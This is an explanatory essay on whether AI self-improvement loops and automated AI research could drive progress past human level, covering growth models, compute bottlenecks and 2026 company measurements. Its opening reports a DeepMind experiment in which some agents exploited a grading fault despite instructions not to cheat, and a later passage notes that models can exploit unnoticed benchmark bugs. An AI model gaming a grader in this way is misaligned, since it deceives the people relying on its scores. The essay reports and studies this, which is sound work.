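AI agents can cheat even in formal mathematics, because developers have to write software around the proof checker, and that software can have faults. In a 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, 100 agents were told not to cheat and worked together on a set of mathematical conjectures. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found a fault in the grading and others learned of it from the shared results. Of the agents, 9% exploited the fault freely and another 5% joined in after refusing at first. The rest didn't exploit it: 24% objected or reported the problem without being asked, and 62% never noticed it.

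More agents objected than cheated, which is encouraging. But the grader gave credit for accepted proofs and none for reporting a fault. The agents were not in training at the time. If they had been, the same scores would have made cheating more likely in the next version and would not have encouraged reporting faults.

A developer can catch much of this by having experts regularly mark a sample of the accepted answers and comparing their marks with the automatic scores. If the scores rise and the experts' marks don't, the model is learning to score higher without giving better answers. This safeguard works only while the experts can tell which answers are right.

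## Whether repeated self-improvement could continue past human level

Once experts can no longer tell which of a model's answers are right, the model can keep improving only if something other than their judgment guides its training. Two loops might provide that guidance. In one, a model answers problems, trains on the answers that pass a check, and repeats. In the other, AI systems do the research that produces the next AI system, which then does the research better. This second loop is recursive self-improvement in the sense of Good's intelligence explosion.

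Genewein and colleagues compare self-improvement loops to the ways people became more capable. They liken better code and chip designs to genetic evolution, and saved proofs, tools and training data to culture. AlphaZero's design stayed fixed, so it improved only through the data from its own games. AI systems could also improve by specialising, as Einstein could work on relativity because other people grew the food. So far, though, groups of AI agents gain mostly from running many similar agents in parallel.

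### Training on checked answers

The first loop works only if the system is better at checking answers than at producing them. Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers right and then judges them. If it approves right and wrong answers equally often, 30% of the approved answers are right, and training on them gains nothing. If it approves 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, 46% of the approved answers are right, and a model that learns to give only such answers reaches 46% accuracy. If the model's judging mistakes are random, a second round raises accuracy to 63% and a third to 77%. But if it always approves the same wrong answers, accuracy stays at 46% however often the process repeats, because the retrained model gives only answers that it already approves of.

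Yuda Song and colleagues measured this effect in their 2024 study *Mind the Gap*. They had language models write many answers to each problem, score their own answers and keep the best. The resulting gain in accuracy is called the "generation-verification gap". Relative to the room left for improvement, the gap was larger for models that had used more computing to learn from text. It almost disappeared on factual questions, since a model that doesn't know a name can't recognise it either. On sudoku, where checking is much easier than solving, only the largest models benefited. Repeating the process brought little further improvement after two or three rounds. The models' answers also became less varied, so the models were less likely to find a right answer in a large number of attempts.

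Those models are old, and a stronger judge might keep the loop going for longer. An exact verifier avoids the problem because it doesn't share the model's blind spots. AlphaGo Zero, for example, was still improving after weeks of playing games scored by the rules of Go. But Yang and colleagues point out that a reliable score has little value if the model keeps meeting familiar problems, so it needs new problems whose answers can be evaluated. A model that sets its own problems can drift into writing variations on a few types.

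Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models get stuck or deteriorate when they train repeatedly on their own unimproved output. The remedy they consider most promising is to use extra computing to improve the answers first, by searching or reasoning for longer, and then train the model to produce the improved answers directly. AlphaZero learned this way. The method can take a model past human level in areas where extra computing reliably produces better answers, but it doesn't provide a way to recognise better legal advice or a better novel.

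### A simple model of AI doing AI research

The second loop could get around that limit by discovering new training methods. Its speed depends on whether better AI speeds up research by more than the remaining discoveries get harder. The simplest growth model captures this with a single number, $r$. Let $S$ be the quality of AI software, measured by how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do, and let $E$ be the total research effort so far:

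$$S=E^{\,r}$$

To double $S$, total effort has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new effort as the last. But AI supplies the effort, and after each doubling it works twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}/2$, or $2^{1/r-1}$, times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the model predicts:

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Third doubling | First ten doublings together |
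|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4.8 months | 3 years |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 years | about 510 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. When $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time. This is physically impossible, so progress has to level off at some point, though possibly far above human level. When $r$ is below 1, the loop slows down by itself. At $r=0.5$, progress would still continue because companies would keep buying chips, but AI research would not set off an intelligence explosion.

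A thousandfold gain in efficiency is also not the same as superintelligence. Developers could use it to run a thousand times as many copies of the same model, but the extra copies wouldn't necessarily find an idea that one copy would miss.

Researchers have tried to estimate $r$ from past progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The plausible ranges include values above and below 1, so these estimates don't show whether the loop would speed up. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of about 1.2, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Its model holds computing power fixed and adds two other unknowns: how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over completely, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Forethought estimates about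 a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in one year.

That percentage looks more precise than the evidence behind it. When *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five AI company employees. The commenter accepted that crude estimates can be useful, but worried that readers would mistake formal presentation for evidence.

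### Whether computing power limits the loop

AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays fixed, most of the researchers may have to wait for results.

According to the automatic summary posted with *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, software at leading companies has grown at a rate of about 1.1, computing power at 1.3 and research labour at 0.85. Computing power gets two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third, so the inputs together have grown at about 1.15, and $r$ is $1.1/1.15$, or 0.96. That is close enough to 1 that either outcome is possible. But if computing power stopped growing, only labour would still contribute, and the effective value of $r$ would fall to 0.32. Each doubling would then take more than four times as long as the last.

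Eth and Davidson (2025) reply in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that better algorithms have also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. If every doubling of software quality also halved the compute needed for an experiment, the same chips could run twice as many experiments, which would keep pace with the AI researchers. The calculation would then give 0.96 again.

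This reply works for ideas that researchers can test on small models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that some innovations depend on scale, so fast software progress may require larger training runs too. A company with a fixed number of chips can run only so many of the largest experiments, however efficient its software is. Epoch AI also notes that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, and correcting this makes an explosion look more likely. It concludes that the net effect is unclear.

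Economists often describe such bottlenecks with a formula in which research labour $L$ and computing power $K$ can partly replace each other. With equal weights, and with both set to 1 today, the pace of progress $Y$ is

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12L^{\rho}+\tfrac12K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

A negative $\rho$ means that unlimited labour can't make up for limited computing. As $L$ grows without limit, $L^\rho$ shrinks to zero and $Y$ approaches $2^{1/|\rho|}$. For $\rho=-0.2$ this is $2^5$, or 32, close to the ceiling of about 30 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The ceiling depends heavily on $\rho$, which nobody has measured well. It is 4 for $\rho=-0.5$ and over 1,000 for $\rho=-0.1$. A 32-fold speed-up would fit a year of software progress into less than two weeks, so a bottleneck could prevent endless acceleration and still allow a very large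 speed-up.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well labour can replace computing in AI research. In their main estimate, labour replaces computing easily, which meets one of their two necessary conditions for an explosion. The other condition is that AI improves itself faster than new ideas get harder to find. When they assume that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, they find the opposite. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on how large an experiment must be for its result to be trusted. AI companies could test this by comparing small-scale and large-scale results.

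### What companies measured in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, tracks how much coding agents help with the company's own research. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. From August to mid-October, the success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

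These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. If researchers stopped delegating work that agents usually fail at, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. OpenAI warns that this may have happened. The success rate also doesn't measure whether the tasks were worth doing. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews in which researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

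Even taken at face value, a 46% task completion rate would not double the speed of research. If a project consisted of equally long tasks and agents did 46% of them instantly, people would still have to do the other 54%, so the project could go at most 1.85 times as fast. Checking the agents' work would reduce the speedup further.

Running time is an even weaker measure. The average researcher's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day in October, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, discussing an earlier figure, noted that OpenAI had not shown a matching increase in scientific output. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the computing available to researchers had also grown substantially, so the agents may not account for the whole increase.

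In OpenAI's survey, one result bears on the dispute about computing power: to keep their agents, the median researcher would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing. Losing 30% of the computing therefore seems about as bad as losing 40% of the people. Under the same kind of calculation that gave 0.96 above, this implies a weight of about 0.59 for computing, close to the two-thirds used there. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, but this one suggests that researchers already consider computing scarcer than staff.

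Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. According to The Rundown AI, this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude produced some of the ratings behind the 26% figure.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at whether the models themselves are improving faster, which is closer to what the growth model needs. METR estimates that progress had roughly doubled in speed, based on an 11-week investigation in which a small team studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9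 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration AI caused.

A single speed-up doesn't determine $r$. If $r$ were above 1, the speed-up would keep growing as the models improved, even without more chips, and detecting that takes repeated measurements. In early 2026, the length of software tasks that AI could complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from that time, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing. METR's assessment of Anthropic found no such slowdown by October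 and no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### Obstacles above human level

Both loops need feedback that still works when the system is better than the people who wrote its tests. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Ordinary benchmarks stop measuring progress as models reach full marks, and models under intense training can exploit bugs that nobody noticed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities involved in AI research are getting harder to measure. AI systems could write tests for each other or compete directly. They could also be scored on open-ended goals such as scientific progress, where success requires real ability, but such feedback is rare and slow. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical test of *general* ability above human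 level. This is probably the most serious obstacle, because a system with bad feedback can keep raising its scores without getting any better.

Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the report, argues that there may be another limit, because AI systems trained on human text can recombine existing concepts but may be unable to form new ones. According to the report, a modern model trained only on science from before Newton would be highly unlikely to reach general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation.

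No person of that time could have reached relativity either, because it took more than two centuries of instruments and intermediate theories. A fairer test would be to train a model on text from before 1905 and see whether it could find special relativity. The theorems of 2026 don't settle the matter, since an entirely new proof can use existing concepts. Training through interaction with the world might let a model form its own concepts, as AlphaGo Zero had to do with Go strategy. Genewein and colleagues add that even if each system stayed near human level, a very large and fast group of them could surpass human organisations.

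Physical experiments set a different kind of limit. A faster computer doesn't speed up a chemical reaction or a cell culture, and building a new chip factory takes years. A system that reasons better can choose its experiments well and so need fewer of them, and simulations can replace some. Software improvements don't need a laboratory, although hardware improvements do.

How much the wait for experiments matters depends on the definition of superintelligence. Human experts have to wait for the same experiments, so a machine can do better science than they do even if the experiments take just as long. A definition that also requires great speed is harder to meet. If a ten-year project includes two years of unavoidable waiting, no machine can finish it in the one year that the standard set by Genewein and colleagues allows.

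Research also tends to get harder as a field uses up its easier discoveries. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes decades. They estimate that better chips, better algorithms and growing investment together multiply the usable computing for AI by about ten a year, which would allow 18 times as many AI researchers in about 15 months. Without the extra investment, the factor is about 4.5 a year and the same increase takes nearly two years. This is a strong reply to the problem of increasing difficulty for the thinking part of research, but it doesn't reduce the cost of experiments. The growth model already includes the increasing difficulty, which is one reason $r$ can be below 1.

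### Experience, scaling and new designs

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue that imitating people can't take AI much beyond what people know, and that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions over months or years. The reward would come from measurable events in the world. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results.

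This would extend automatic feedback to many tasks that have no exact verifier, and the feedback would not depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. But many such signals arrive slowly and have several causes. A user may sleep better because of the assistant's advice or because a noisy neighbour moved away. An agent could also improve the measured result in ways that harm the user, so someone still has to choose the signals carefully.

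Like the companies that train language models with reinforcement learning (RL), Silver and Sutton think RL can go far beyond human ability, but they doubt that language models are the right foundation. In September 2025 Sutton told Patel that language models are a dead end because they learn to imitate what people say and have no goal of their own in the world. Early in 2026 Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company built around learning from experience.

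Amodei expects RL on language models to become more general as developers add more kinds of tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also expects rapid progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* reported a promise of big leaps around the release of GPT-5.5. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Pachocki was describing the dangers of acceleration and calling for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown by AI companies. A deliberate slowdown could therefore also stall the research loop, even if the loop works technically.

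The Decoder also notes that a growing number of researchers consider language models a dead end and want new designs. Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, is one of the best-known critics. In their paper, Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data, combined with "world models" that let it predict the effects of its actions. They expect such a system to adapt to new tasks with little practice. Language models already learn by predicting text, so the main differences are what the system predicts and whether it can use its predictions to plan.

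Their other main argument, that specialised systems will beat general ones, is a weaker objection to the research loop than it seems, because AI research is itself a specialised job. A system that was excellent at AI research but poor at negotiation could still design its successors.

The same applies if language models turn out to be the wrong foundation. Genewein and colleagues point out that even AI systems below human level may speed up the search for a better approach, so a language model could help researchers find a design capable of superintelligence without reaching it itself. There is some evidence of such help, though within the current approach. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's agent Codex had helped produce key insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. One of the researchers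 had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.
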